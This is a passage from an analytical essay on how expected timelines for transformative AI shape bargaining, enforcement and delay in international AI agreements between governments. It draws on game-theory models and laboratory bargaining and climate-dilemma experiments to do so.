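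### Hiding a short timeline

State 1's share would rise from 20% to 50% if it could persuade state 2 that it too expects a wait of about seventeen years. A government that privately expects transformative AI soon therefore has reason to hide that expectation. Binmore and colleagues describe this as a general feature of bargaining with private information, since a weak side may copy a strong side's behaviour to get the same deal.

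A government that expects a long wait for transformative AI then has to prove that it isn't bluffing. In a model by Anat Admati and Motty Perry, which Binmore and colleagues summarise, a strong bargainer does this by waiting longer than a weak one would. Suppose, as in the last case, that state 1, the worried government, can have 20% now or 50% later. Given its forecast, it would choose the later offer if the wait were shorter than about 3.3 years. An unworried government would have to hold out at least that long to distinguish itself, and would be willing to, because half the gain after 3.3 years is still worth 40% to it today. Yet by the worried government's forecast, there is a 56% chance that transformative AI would arrive in that time.

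Persuading the rival that the date is near works as well as hiding one's own urgency. If state 2 came to share state 1's hazard rate of 0.25, the two would again split the gain equally, and neither would have a reason to stall. But a government that tries this and fails reveals how badly it wants a deal. American officials took that risk when they raised runaway AI with China in Switzerland in 2024. The rival also has reason to distrust the warning, because believing it would mean accepting a smaller share.

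Governments can't completely conceal their forecasts, because they have to justify budgets and export controls in public, and AI companies publish forecasts too. Officials may find it easier to hide how much weight their leaders give those forecasts.

### How people bargain in the laboratory

Until recently there was little direct evidence that patience helps a bargainer. Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2024) tested this in *Patience Is Power* by having pairs of people divide money with alternating offers. All the bargaining took place in one session, but each rejected offer delayed the payments, by a week for some participants and a month for others. The researchers assigned these delays at random and told both members of a pair which delay each faced. After every rejection, the computer also had a 25% chance of ending the game.

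Those with the weekly delay got better terms, but the effect was less than 3.5% of the money. Kim and colleagues attribute the small effect to equal splits, which made up about half of all opening offers. Another likely reason is the design. Both players faced the same 25% risk, and the model predicts that a shared risk shrinks the advantage of patience. For people who discount at 10% a year, the formula gives a first proposer 57.8% of the money with the weekly delay and 56.7% with the monthly one. Many people are far less patient than that over short waits, which would widen the predicted gap. Even so, the small effect is weak evidence that patience would matter little between governments facing years of delay.

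When Kim and colleagues postponed everyone's payment by an extra week, so that even an immediate agreement paid nothing that day, the weekly bargainers' advantage was no longer statistically significant. Patience seemed to help mainly when the other side was tempted by money it could have at once. This may matter more for AI talks than the earlier result, because an AI agreement would rarely offer such immediate gains, and most of its benefits would come years after signing.

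Earlier experiments give the theory less support. According to *Discounting in finite time bargaining experiments*, bargainers in the classic laboratory games did not respond to discount factors or to the number of rounds. Kim and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Paola Manzini in which players learned how patient their opponents were but made much the same opening offers regardless. In Kim and colleagues' own study, participants' measured patience was only weakly related to how they bargained. The conditions the researchers announced to both sides had a clearer effect, which suggests that what a bargainer believes about the other side's patience matters more than the patience itself.

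### Why real talks take so long

In Rubinstein's model, states agree on the first offer. About three-quarters of the pairs in Kim's experiment did so too, but the nine treaties in the earlier table took a median of 2.8 years to reach signature. Losses from delay can't explain this by themselves, because in the model they are the reason to agree at once. Muthoo names two causes that the basic model leaves out: private information and public promises that would hurt a leader who backed down. In a rival model by Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, each side chooses how tough to be, and delay does occur. Negotiators also spend part of the time on technical work, such as defining what a treaty covers, which no bargaining model of this kind includes.

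The prediction of a single outcome can also fail when there are more than two players. Binmore and colleagues report an example by Avner Shaked in which three players must all agree on a division. Any division can result unless the players discount the future very heavily. The formulas may therefore be somewhat informative about talks between Washington and Beijing, but they are of very little use for understanding a body of 128 states that works by consensus.

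Even with two players, the equilibrium is unique only if the terms are finely divisible. If the players can divide a dollar only into whole cents and δ is above 0.99 per round, any division can again be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, if terms move in steps of a tenth of the gain, δ need only be above 0.90, and most governments would exceed that if they exchanged offers every month. Some treaty terms come in steps at least that large, such as whether inspectors may enter a data centre. Binmore and colleagues think people usually notice small differences in money more readily than small differences in time, in which case the prediction would still hold for cash but not for inspections.

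The model also assumes that the two states do nothing to each other while they disagree. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) let the players act between offers in ways that affect them both, and found that several outcomes become possible. Governments negotiating over AI would be in this position, since each could keep building AI systems and restricting the other's chip supply.

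### When no settlement suits both

In all these models, a deal takes effect by itself once both sides accept it. Without that assumption, unequal patience can prevent a settlement. In *Stall Wars*, Spaniel, Bils and Judd (2020) studied two states in a dispute that would take several years to resolve by fighting. Each state holds part of what they are fighting over until the war ends, and the winner then takes everything. A weak side may fight simply to keep its part for a while. The Tamil Tigers governed their own territory in Sri Lanka for more than two decades before losing their war.

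Let p be state A's chance of winning, q its share during the fighting, cA and cB the two sides' yearly costs, and T the length of the war in years. No settlement satisfies both when

(δA^T − δB^T)(p − q) > (1 − δA^T)cA + (1 − δB^T)cB.

A settlement always exists if the war would end at once or never end, if the states are equally patient, or if the shares during the war match the expected result. A settlement may not exist when a patient state expects to win but holds little in the meantime. The impatient state demands a large share because it holds one now, and the patient state demands one because it will probably win later.

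A contest over AI could have this structure without any fighting. Suppose an impatient state leads today and enjoys 70% of the benefits, while a patient follower has a 70% chance of eventually taking everything. Let δ be 0.80 for the leader and 0.95 for the follower, and suppose each loses 5% of the benefits a year by competing. The table shows the smallest permanent share each would accept instead of competing.

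| Length of contest | Patient follower | Impatient leader | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 68% | 37% | 105% |
| 7 years | 56% | 58% | 114% |
| 20 years | 41% | 65% | 106% |
| 40 years | 31% | 65% | 96% |

Only the forty-year contest allows a deal that both states would prefer to competing. The leader could keep its 70% for as long as the contest would have lasted, then give the follower the share it could expect to win. But when the time came, the leader would do better to break its promise and compete for a few more years. Spaniel and colleagues call this a commitment problem and find that letting the states renegotiate does not remove it.

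It is hard to say which real governments fit this pattern. Spaniel and colleagues cite research arguing that autocratic leaders generally look further ahead than elected ones, because they face no term limits and less competition, but note that some autocrats worry about coups. An American lead and a more patient Chinese leadership would match the example, though the Chinese leadership's patience and China's chances of overtaking the United States are both guesses.

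Spaniel and colleagues say that war occurs only when the conflict would last a middling length of time. Their formula is slightly less favourable to short contests, since if a contest of any length prevents a settlement, a one-year contest does too. The gap between the two states' demands is widest at a middling length, which is seven years in this example. A middling horizon is the worst time for states like these to seek a settlement, whereas under the middling-horizon hypothesis it would be the best. Two equally patient states would not have this problem at any horizon.

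## Does a longer future make agreement easier or harder?

No court can force a government to keep an AI agreement. Each party complies only while it expects to lose more by cheating than it would gain. Most of that loss is future cooperation, so its size depends on how long the parties expect to keep dealing with each other. Political scientists call the effect of these expectations the shadow of the future. Expecting a longer relationship makes governments more likely to keep an agreement, but it can also make them slower to agree on terms.

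### What keeps a deal in force

Axelrod, in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, made the classic case for a long shadow with a game called the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Under a cap on training runs, for instance, a government could stay below the cap or secretly exceed it. The payoffs in each round are:

- T = 5 (the temptation) for cheating while the other side complies
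- R = 3 (the reward) for each side when both comply
- P = 1 (the punishment) for each side when both cheat
- S = 0 for complying while the other side cheats

In a single round, cheating pays better whatever the other side does. Repetition changes this because each side can respond to what the other did earlier. Suppose that after any violation both sides would cheat for good. A government that always complies receives R every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ) today. One that cheats receives T once and P in every later round, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good when

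δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With Axelrod's payoffs, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5, so a government complies if it values the next round at least half as much as this one. A milder response to cheating requires more patience. Under Tit for Tat, which copies the other side's last move, the threshold rises to 0.67 because a cheater can restore cooperation by complying again.

Axelrod found a real case of cooperation in the trenches of the First World War, where soldiers often avoided shooting to kill as long as the other side did the same. The same small units faced each other for long periods, so each could retaliate if the other broke the truce.

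### When transformative AI ends the game

Suppose that once transformative AI arrives, neither government can reward or punish the other for what it did before. δ then has to include the chance that the next round never comes. If a government discounts at rate r, transformative AI arrives at hazard rate λ, and cheating takes D years to detect, then

δ = e^(−(r + λ)D).

Suppose r is 0.03 and D is one year. If the hazard rate is 0.20, which puts the median arrival three and a half years away, δ is about 0.79 and the deal holds. If the median arrival is one year away, δ is about 0.49 and the deal fails.

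The deal would hold if violations were detected faster. If inspectors could catch a violation within three months, δ would be 0.83 even with a median of one year. With these payoffs, the deal holds if the median is at least slightly longer than the time needed to detect cheating. Axelrod concludes that arms control agreements can be stable only if violations are detected before they add up to an advantage that retaliation can't cancel.

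The payoff from cheating matters just as much. If it were 20 instead of 5, the threshold would be 0.89. The median arrival date would then have to be at least 8.5 years away with one-year detection, or 1.7 years away with three-month detection. Nobody knows the payoff from cheating on an AI agreement, but it is probably higher for a halt than for a rule on reporting chips, so a halt would need faster detection or a later arrival date.

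Axelrod adds that the players must not know when the game will end. If both know which round is the last, neither has a reason to comply in it. They then have nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. With a constant hazard rate, there is always some chance of another round. Tingley reports in *The Dark Side of the Future* that the economist Pedro Dal Bó compared games of a known length with games that had an uncertain end but lasted equally long on average. Dal Bó found that the effect of repetition came from the chance of further play and not simply from the number of rounds. Two governments that both plan for transformative AI to arrive in one particular year would therefore find it harder to keep a deal than two that accept that the date is uncertain.

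In theory, a rising hazard rate brings the problem back. In the earlier forecast, the rate starts at zero and climbs steadily, with a median of four years. If transformative AI had not arrived after about seven years, the rate would be too high for one-year detection to keep the deal in force. Both governments could foresee this today, so the reasoning about last rounds would start from that point. In practice, they would probably disagree about when that point comes. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives such last-round effects little weight because they can disappear if the players don't share knowledge of the final date.

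Expecting a decisive event soon may still harm cooperation. Tingley cites Stephen Van Evera's argument that the shadow of the future was short in Europe before 1914 because many people expected a war or a peaceful shift of power to settle control of the continent. Governments that expect AI to settle the balance of power could likewise give less weight to their later dealings with each other. Van Evera also stressed longer-term fears about who would control Europe, so the case supports more than one explanation.

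### Bargaining before enforcement

Fearon accepts that a longer future makes deals easier to enforce, but points out that governments first have to choose a deal to enforce. Nearly always, both governments would prefer any of several deals to no deal, but they disagree about which is best. His model therefore has a bargaining phase followed by an enforcement phase.

In the bargaining phase, two states choose between two deals. A deal gives state 1 a benefit of z a year and state 2 a benefit of 1 − z. State 1 prefers the deal where z equals x, and state 2 prefers the deal where z equals y, which is lower than x. Both states hold out until one accepts the other's preferred deal, which game theorists call a war of attrition. For each year without an agreement, state 1 loses c1 and state 2 loses c2.

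In the enforcement phase, the states play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the chosen deal. A state that cheats receives a per year until the other side detects it, D years later, and from then on both cheat for good. State 1 will comply if

rD ≤ ln[(a + c1)/(a − z)],

and state 2 will comply if

rD ≤ ln[(a + c2)/(a − 1 + z)].

Patience and fast detection help here too. In the model, lopsided deals are also harder to enforce, because the state with the worse terms has less to lose by cheating. Suppose a is 2, both costs are 1, detection takes a year, and the hazard rate is added to a 3% discount rate. An equal split then holds if the median arrival is more than about 1.05 years away, while an 80–20 split requires a median more than about 1.4 years away.

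If the states expect neither deal to hold, they have no reason to bargain seriously. Fearon predicts vague commitments in such cases, or talks about how to make monitoring possible. If they expect both deals to hold, each has a reason to hold out for the one it prefers. The better deal is worth (x − y)/r more than the worse one. For each year that state 1 waits for it, the state gives up the y it could have had and also pays c1. In equilibrium, neither knows when the other will give in, but each gives in at a constant rate that makes waiting and conceding equally attractive to its opponent. If the states don't settle at once, the expected delay is

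(x − y) / (r[1 + c1 + c2 − (x − y)]).

In Fearon's example, x is 1, y is 0, and each state loses 5 a year without a deal. The average delay is one year when both states discount at 10%, as he assumes, and would be 3.3 years at 3%. Patient states hold out longer because they value the later benefits of the better deal more and lose less when any deal comes late. The patience that makes an agreement enforceable therefore also prolongs the talks.

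A state that holds out in multiparty talks also risks the others signing without it. Fearon expects this risk to shorten standoffs, but only for states whose participation isn't essential. The risk would put little pressure on Washington or Beijing in talks about a cap on frontier training.

### The early Cold War as a standoff

Fearon applies the model to the nuclear arms race of the 1950s and 1960s. Both superpowers expected to face each other for a long time, so by Axelrod's argument they had good reason to improve verification and stop racing. They kept racing, partly because neither could monitor the other. The Soviet Union refused inspections on its territory, and Nikita Khrushchev did not believe inspectors who promised not to spy. Serious bargaining began in the early 1960s over a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests, which each side could easily detect. Satellites later made it possible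 to check limits on missiles. From then on, the main obstacle to the first strategic arms agreement, SALT I, was the dispute over who would give way on which missiles to count and how many each side could keep.

Fearon's best evidence that the Americans were holding out for better terms in the 1950s is a June 1955 memo by US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles. Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that this gave the United States bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished." He thought the race was expensive but expected the Soviet Union, which lasted another 36 years, to give in first.

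The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues instead that most American officials in this period preferred an unrestricted arms race to any agreement they could realistically have reached. If so, there was no deal to hold out for. Fearon replies that Dulles and Eisenhower were bargaining over the whole Cold War, in which both sides had something to gain from a settlement. One memo isn't enough to decide between these views, and the lack of monitoring could explain much of the deadlock by itself.

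Fearon also compares agreements by how long states expect them to last. Border disputes, such as the one between Russia and Japan over the Kuril Islands, often last for decades, while central banks quickly reach short-term agreements to support a currency together. This pattern fits his theory, but territory differs from exchange rates in many other ways. Fearon admits he can't measure governments' discount rates well enough to test the theory properly.

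### Short, middling and long horizons

The two phases together predict how the expected date of transformative AI affects the chance of an agreement. The table uses Fearon's formulas with the hazard rate added to r. One deal splits the benefits 80–20 and the other 20–80. As before, a is 2, both costs are 1, the discount rate is 3%, and detection takes a year. The inputs are invented, and the results describe the slowest outcome the model allows, since the states could also settle at once. The last two columns give the chance of an agreement within five years and the chance of one before transformative AI arrives.

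| Median arrival | Average length of bargaining | Agreement within 5 years | Same, if 2 years of technical work come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 8.3 years | 45% | 30% |
| 20 years | 3.9 years | 68% | 48% |
| 6 years | 1.7 years | 81% | 58% |
| 2 years | 0.7 years | 81% | 40% |
| 1 year | No serious talks | 0% | 0% |

When transformative AI is expected to be far off, the states can enforce an agreement but have a strong incentive to hold out for the better of two deals. An earlier expected arrival makes the better deal less valuable, so they settle sooner. If the median arrival time is only one year away, neither deal would hold, so they have nothing to bargain over. If they also need two years of technical work before they can bargain, agreement is most likely when the median arrival time is about six years away.

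This supports the middling-horizon hypothesis, but only when success means an agreement within a few years. If the states could take as long as they liked, their chance of agreeing before transformative AI arrived would be highest when its arrival was very distant. The fall to zero in the last row also depends on how quickly they can detect cheating. If detection took three months, they could keep either deal even with a median of one year.

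### Would the game really end?

The table assumes that the agreement does not affect what each state receives after transformative AI arrives, which may be wrong. An industrial revolution could transform both economies and still leave two governments that trade with each other and fear each other's weapons. If the agreement has an even chance of surviving the arrival, only half of the hazard rate should be included in the discount rate. With a median arrival time of one year, this raises the δ in Axelrod's game from 0.49 to 0.69, which is high enough for the deal to hold.

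The same change would slow the talks, because the better deal would keep its value for longer. The effect would be strongest for an agreement on how to share the benefits of transformative AI. Most of those benefits would come after it arrives, so even governments that expected it next year would have reason to bargain hard. An incident channel might also remain useful after that point, but a cap designed to delay transformative AI probably would not. The assumption that the game ends when transformative AI arrives therefore suits a cap better.

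Transformative AI could instead give one side a lead so large that it no longer feared retaliation. Cheating to win that lead would then be far more tempting than it is under Axelrod's payoffs. A long future can also make agreement harder when bargaining power is going to shift. In Tingley's laboratory games, where one player's bargaining strength was going to change, a higher chance of further play led to more costly breakdowns.

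### When the terms can be reopened

Governments have less to fight over if they can renegotiate later. At a discount rate of 3%, having the better deal for five years is worth about 14% as much as having it permanently. A short agreement should therefore be quicker to negotiate than a permanent one. But Fearon notes that repeated talks within an established institution create precedents, which can decide who gets what in later rounds. If governments expect the first AI agreement to set the pattern for the rest, making it temporary will save less time than you would expect from the 14% figure.

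Elections complicate this further. *International Negotiations in the Shadow of Elections* (Melnick and Smith, 2022) models agreements that leaders may later renegotiate. Leaders bargain with an eye to who will hold office later, and an offer made before an election can affect who wins. A government might therefore hold back its best offer until a more agreeable partner takes office, or make it early to help that partner win.

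### Is private information needed for delay?

In the model behind the table, the states delay even though each knows exactly what the other stands to gain and lose. This result depends on limiting them to two possible deals. If they had the same information but could offer any compromise, they would agree at once in most bargaining models, including Rubinstein's. Fearon defends the two-deal version by arguing that leaders often find it hard to make new offers, because ministries and interest groups at home have to approve each one.

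He also gives a version in which each state knows its own cost of going without a deal, which is between 1 and 2, but not the other's. Each of the two possible deals gives all the benefits to one side. A state with cost c holds out for (1/r) ln[c/(2(c − 1))] years. At a discount rate r of 10%, that is about 14 months for a state with a cost of 1.8 and four years for one with a cost of 1.5. As in Admati and Perry's model, the states that lose less by waiting hold out longer. Halving the discount rate again doubles the delay.

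When states can propose compromises but have private information, theory gives no clear answer. In some equilibria they settle quickly, while in others greater patience prolongs the standoff. Fearon cites work by Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul in which uncertainty about the other side's bargaining strategy leads to a war of attrition under almost any bargaining procedure, as long as offers come in quick succession.

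Private information can also end talks. Leventoğlu and Tarar, in *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?*, study a dispute in which one state would rather fight than accept the status quo, and its rival doesn't know how costly the dissatisfied state would find a war. If the dissatisfied state is patient enough, it can answer a poor first offer with a counter-offer, and the two can still settle peacefully. In the Agadir crisis of 1911, for example, Germany demanded the whole French Congo and eventually accepted much less. A very impatient state goes to war at once because it puts too little value on a later settlement. In AI talks, the equivalent of going to war would be to leave the talks and race to build transformative AI. A government that expected transformative AI within a year or two might do so after one bad offer, even if a few more rounds would have produced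 terms that both sides preferred.

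## What does not knowing the date do to the will to settle?

A government that doesn't know when transformative AI will arrive can sign an agreement now or wait to see how AI develops. Waiting may have option value, which is the gain from postponing a decision that is hard to reverse until one knows more. It also risks losing the chance to sign.

### What a year of waiting is worth

Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that timelines are short. If they are, an agreement averts a loss of 100. If they are long, the agreement does no good and costs 10, perhaps in economic growth that the country gives up. Signing now is worth

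0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 10 = 23.

Now suppose that a year of waiting would reveal the truth. The government would then sign only if timelines were short, so it would never pay the 10 for nothing. But if timelines are short, there is a chance q that the window for an agreement closes during that year. Waiting is therefore worth

0.3 × 100 × (1 − q) = 30(1 − q).

If the window were certain to stay open, waiting would be worth 30, and the option value would be 7. Waiting is better than signing only if q, the chance that the window closes, is below 7/30, or about 23%.

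More generally, let p be the chance that timelines are short, L the loss that the agreement averts and C its cost if they are long. Waiting is better when

q < (1 − p)C / (pL).

| Chance that timelines are short | Value of signing now | Waiting is better if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 90% |
| 20% | 12 | 40% |
| 30% | 23 | 23% |
| 50% | 45 | 10% |

News of faster AI progress weakens the case for waiting in two ways. It raises p, which lowers the risk a government should tolerate, and it probably also raises q.

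The constant hazard rate gives a rough estimate of q. If the median arrival in the short case is four years away, there is a 16% chance that transformative AI arrives within the year. Waiting is then slightly better, at 25 against 23 for signing. If the median is two years away, q is 29% and the government should sign. The two choices are equal at a median of about 2.6 years. Other events can also close the window. Scher and colleagues warn that AI hardware may spread until nobody can monitor it reliably. With a four-year median, an additional 10% chance of that happening within the year would raise q from 16% to 24%, which would make signing the better choice.

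A year of evidence is also unlikely to settle the question completely. Suppose the evidence points to the right answer with probability a, and the government signs only if it points to short timelines. Waiting is then worth 30a(1 − q) − 7(1 − a). Even if the window can't close, that value exceeds 23 only when the evidence is right more than 81% of the time. If the evidence is right 90% of the time, waiting is better only if q is below 12%.

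The example also assumes that a government that signs cannot limit its losses by leaving later. If it could leave after a year, having lost 2 instead of 10, waiting would be better only if q were below 5%. A government therefore has less reason to postpone an agreement that it can leave after losing little.

### Slow diffusion and closing windows

The best-known argument for patience comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI's transformative effects to take decades, because companies must turn new methods into useful products and then reorganise their work around them. They compare AI to electricity. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, productivity statistics still showed little benefit, because factory owners first had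 to redesign their buildings and production lines. If AI spreads in the same way, short timelines are unlikely, and governments will have years of warning.

Narayanan and Kapoor would not accept the calculation above. They regard probabilities of AI catastrophe as personal judgments, because there are no similar past events from which to estimate them. They recommend policies that would help, or at least do no harm, however AI turns out. These include early-warning systems, incident reporting and more international cooperation on AI. In the example, such a policy has a cost C of zero, so waiting is never better, whatever the probabilities. An incident channel between Washington and Beijing nearly meets this standard.

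A cap on training would have serious drawbacks if timelines turned out to be long. Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI. They argue that enforcing such limits would take unprecedented international coordination, and that concentrating AI in a few companies would make any failure more damaging.

They expect the disagreement about AI risk to last because evidence is unlikely to resolve it. If so, governments would learn little from a year's delay, and the option to wait would be worth little, which weakens the case for waiting. They want governments to fund research and monitor how people use AI, which would make a delay more informative, but governments could also do that after signing an agreement.

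The forecasters at the AI Futures Project reply in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that certainty may come too late. Narayanan and Kapoor use the example of the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 seemed to have a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more measurements resolved the uncertainty. The AI Futures Project instead cites early March 2020, when some commentators thought it too speculative to worry that COVID-19 would spread outside China as it had inside.

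Astronomers had seven years, and watching the asteroid for longer did not change its course. COVID-19 spread while people were still collecting evidence. AI is probably more like the virus, since developers would produce the evidence by building the systems that an agreement might restrict. Still, the pandemic is a single case, so it shows that the time to act can run out quickly but not how often that happens. The AI Futures Project concedes that other alarms came to nothing, and gives the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet as a possible example.

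Narayanan and Kapoor do not apply their argument about slow diffusion to every danger. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they point out that an attacker can use AI to cause harm without waiting for companies to reorganise. They would respond by strengthening the defences of infrastructure such as hospitals and power grids. In their view, restricting access to the best models gains a few months at most, because rivals soon catch up.

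This disagreement is about what an agreement could achieve as well as about dates. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, and Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent for AI. Scher and colleagues base their draft treaty on the belief that advanced chips are one. If a cap would avert a loss of only 25 instead of 100, waiting would be better unless q were above 93%. A government could therefore expect transformative AI soon and still see little reason to hurry into a cap.

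### Two governments with different dates

Both governments have to sign, so the one that expects a longer timeline can make both wait. Suppose each faces the payoffs in the example, but the first puts the chance of short timelines at 30% and the second puts it at 10%. If q is 60%, signing now is worth 23 to the first government and waiting is worth 12. For the second, signing now is worth 1 and waiting is worth 4. The first could offer the second any payment between 3 and 11 to sign now, and both would be better off by their own estimates.

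This solution fails when the window is less likely to close. If q is 30%, the first government would lose only 2 by waiting while the second would gain 6, so no payment would satisfy both.

Governments may also postpone a settlement because each expects to have a stronger hand later. Economists call this optimism, and many have blamed it for delays in bargaining. *Bargaining without a Common Prior* (Yildiz, 2003) shows that optimism alone may not be enough to cause delay, though it can be when there are only two rounds. Suppose two people are dividing a dollar that keeps 70% of its value from one round to the next, and each is certain of making every later offer. With two rounds, whoever makes the last offer can take everything. Each therefore expects a dollar in the second round, which is worth 70 cents in the first. Satisfying both would take $1.40, so they don't settle in the first round.

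With four rounds, the outcome changes:

- In the third round, they again fail to agree, for the same reason as before.
- In the second round, each expects to wait until the fourth for the dollar, which makes it worth 49 cents. Whoever makes the offer can give the other person 49 cents and keep 51.
- In the first round, each expects to receive those 51 cents in the next one. They are worth about 36 cents now, so a dollar is more than enough for both, and they settle immediately.

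Yildiz proves that two players who will remain optimistic for long enough always settle at once, provided each knows what the other believes. Neither gains much by waiting, because the other will be just as stubborn later.

He also studies players who disagree about the chance that the talks will break down, as two governments with different timelines do. They too settle at once, however far apart their estimates are. The disagreement affects the terms instead, as in the earlier example where the worried state accepted a fifth of the gain.

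This result assumes that both sides get nothing if the talks break down. As before, two governments that each expect to win a race may find no division that satisfies both.

Optimism can also delay a settlement if it has an end date. Suppose each government is certain that a known event T years away, such as a change of leadership in the other country, will let it dictate terms. They won't settle beforehand as long as 2δ^T is greater than 1. With an annual discount factor δ of 0.95, they would wait for an event up to about 13 years away. If transformative AI had a median arrival time of four years and would leave them nothing to bargain over, they would wait only about three. Expecting transformative AI soon therefore makes governments less willing to hold out.

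It is unclear how much of the delay in real negotiations optimism explains. Yildiz cites a 1989 study by Farber and Bazerman, who concluded that optimism could not account for how often parties settled before going to arbitration.

### Waiting for the other side to change its mind

In that model, the players hardly revise their beliefs. Governments bargaining over AI would see new systems every few months and might revise theirs a great deal. Yildiz, in *Waiting to Persuade* (2004), adds this kind of learning and finds that it can cause long delays. A player who believes it has a strong position expects events to convince the other side of this, so it waits for the other side to accept its terms. Agreement is delayed when both players reason this way.

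How long they wait depends on three quantities. Let y be the size of the disagreement at the start. If each side expects to make 75% of future offers, their estimates add up to 150%, which is 50 points too many, so y is 0.5. Let h be the number of years it takes for the disagreement to halve, and r the rate at which both sides discount the future. When offers follow each other quickly, they settle no later than

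√(hy/r) − h

years after the talks begin, or at once if this is negative. If yhr is below 4/27, they also settle no earlier than √(hy/3r) − h.

If y is 0.5, h is two years and r is 3%, the players take between 1.3 and 3.8 years to settle. They settle sooner if they share a risk that transformative AI will end the talks. When its median arrival is twenty years away, they take between 0.3 and 1.9 years, and when it is four years away, they settle within three months. In this model, a nearer date reduces the time governments spend waiting for each other to be persuaded.

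The players settle while they still partly disagree. In the first case, between 35% and 60% of the original disagreement would remain. They stop waiting once new evidence changes their minds too slowly to justify further delay. If the disagreement took more than about 17 years to halve, they would settle immediately. Governments with fixed opinions about AI might therefore reach a deal sooner than governments that are open to evidence.

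Yildiz gives the Israeli-Palestinian conflict as an example. The two sides could disagree about how far American mediators would favour each of them, and learn more from each American proposal. In AI talks, the evidence would be about the technology. If one government wanted a strict cap and the other only an incident channel, and each expected the next few years of AI progress to persuade the other, both would have a reason to wait.

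The incentives are less symmetrical if the states are only dividing the gain from an agreement. Take again the two states with medians of about three and seventeen years, where the worried state would get 20% of the gain today. Suppose the worried state expects new evidence to alarm its rival within a year, which would lead to an equal split. By its own forecast, half the gain next year is worth 38% of the gain today. The unworried state expects to keep getting 80%, and 80% next year is worth 75% to it today. Each state demands at least what it expects from waiting, and these demands add up to 113% of the gain, so they don't settle.

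But the unworried state might instead expect its rival to calm down. The two would then also split the gain equally, and half the gain next year is worth only 47% of the gain to the unworried state today. The two states' demands now add up to about 85% of the gain, so they can settle at once. The unworried state benefits from its rival's fear only while that fear lasts, so it has a reason to settle quickly.

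In all these models, each side knows what the other believes. Yildiz expects that if beliefs are private, governments will gain from appearing confident and hard to persuade, since a rival won't wait in the hope of persuading a government that never changes its mind. This gives a government one more reason to hide a short timeline.

When more than two optimistic players bargain, their optimism can cause delay even if it never fades, according to Yildiz's account of an earlier version of Ali (2006). The result that persistent optimists settle at once may therefore hold for talks between Washington and Beijing but not for a UN conference.

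### A deal for both forecasts

Two governments that disagree about the date can also make an agreement whose terms depend on what happens. Suppose one government thinks AI has a 60% chance of reaching an agreed level of capability within five years, and the other thinks the chance is 20%. The first would gain 15 from a cap on training if AI reached that level and nothing otherwise. The second would lose 10 whenever the cap was in force.

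A cap that starts immediately is worth 9 to the first state, which is too little to compensate the second for its loss of 10. If the cap takes effect only once AI reaches the agreed level, it is still worth 9 to the first state, provided it starts early enough to help. The second state expects to lose only 2, because it thinks the cap will probably never apply. Any payment between 2 and 9 from the first state to the second would leave both better off by their own forecasts.

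Disagreement makes this deal easier because the worried state gets protection in the case it fears, and the sceptical state is paid for a promise it doesn't expect to have to act on. If both states put the chance at 40%, the conditional cap would be worth 6 to one and cost the other 4, so the range of payments that suits both would be much smaller.

Yıldız's *Bargaining over Risky Assets* shows more generally that if the parties can arrange every efficient division of what they are bargaining over, immediate agreement is always a possible equilibrium, even when they are optimistic. No treaty could cover that many possibilities, but a few well-chosen conditions might give the parties less reason to wait.

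A conditional deal has weaknesses too. Both states must be able to tell when AI has reached the agreed level, and a state that would lose from the cap has reason to hide that this has happened. The sceptical state must also accept the cap just after learning that AI is more powerful than it expected, when it may be most tempted to break its promise.

### Whether, how much and when

Besides not knowing the date, governments may be unsure whether AI will cause serious harm at all, or how much they would have to do to prevent it. Researchers have tested these kinds of uncertainty in games about climate change, where a group loses money if it fails to reach a target.

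*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced the basic game. Six players each start with €40 and can put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reaches €120, everyone keeps whatever they have left. Otherwise, they lose it with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that repeated the game, the fund was meant to pay for a newspaper advertisement about climate change.

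These versions vary how likely the harm is to occur. If all six players contribute their fair share of €20, each keeps €20. If nobody contributes, each can expect to keep €4 when the risk is 90%, €20 when it is 50% and €36 when it is 10%. Cooperation clearly pays only at the highest risk. Inter Press Service reported that even at that risk, only five of ten groups reached the target. At the lower risks, groups generally failed to reach it.

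A moderate risk may be especially hard to deal with. Hilbe, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2013) modelled the game mathematically in *The Evolution of Strategic Timing in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* and found that spreading contributions over several rounds matters most at this level of risk, because it lets players respond to each other. This gives governments that are unsure whether AI will do serious harm a reason to make concessions in stages.

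Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, compared uncertainty about how bad the harm would be with uncertainty about how much the group had to contribute to avoid it. When players knew the target, they almost always avoided disaster, even if they were unsure how large the loss would be. When they didn't know the target, cooperation collapsed. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025) reviews later experiments and reports the same pattern, but also reports that an uncertain target still produces more cooperation than no target.

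An example from Milinski's game shows why the target matters so much. Suppose players know that they need €120, and the other five have contributed €100. The sixth player can either add €20 and keep €20 for certain, or add nothing and have a 10% chance of keeping €40, so contributing is clearly worthwhile.

Now suppose the target could be any amount from €100 to €140. The group has raised €100, and each player has about €23 left. Another euro lowers the chance of missing the target by 1 in 40. At a 90% risk of loss, that euro saves the person who gives it about 52 cents on average but saves the group about €3.15, so each player would like somebody else to give it.

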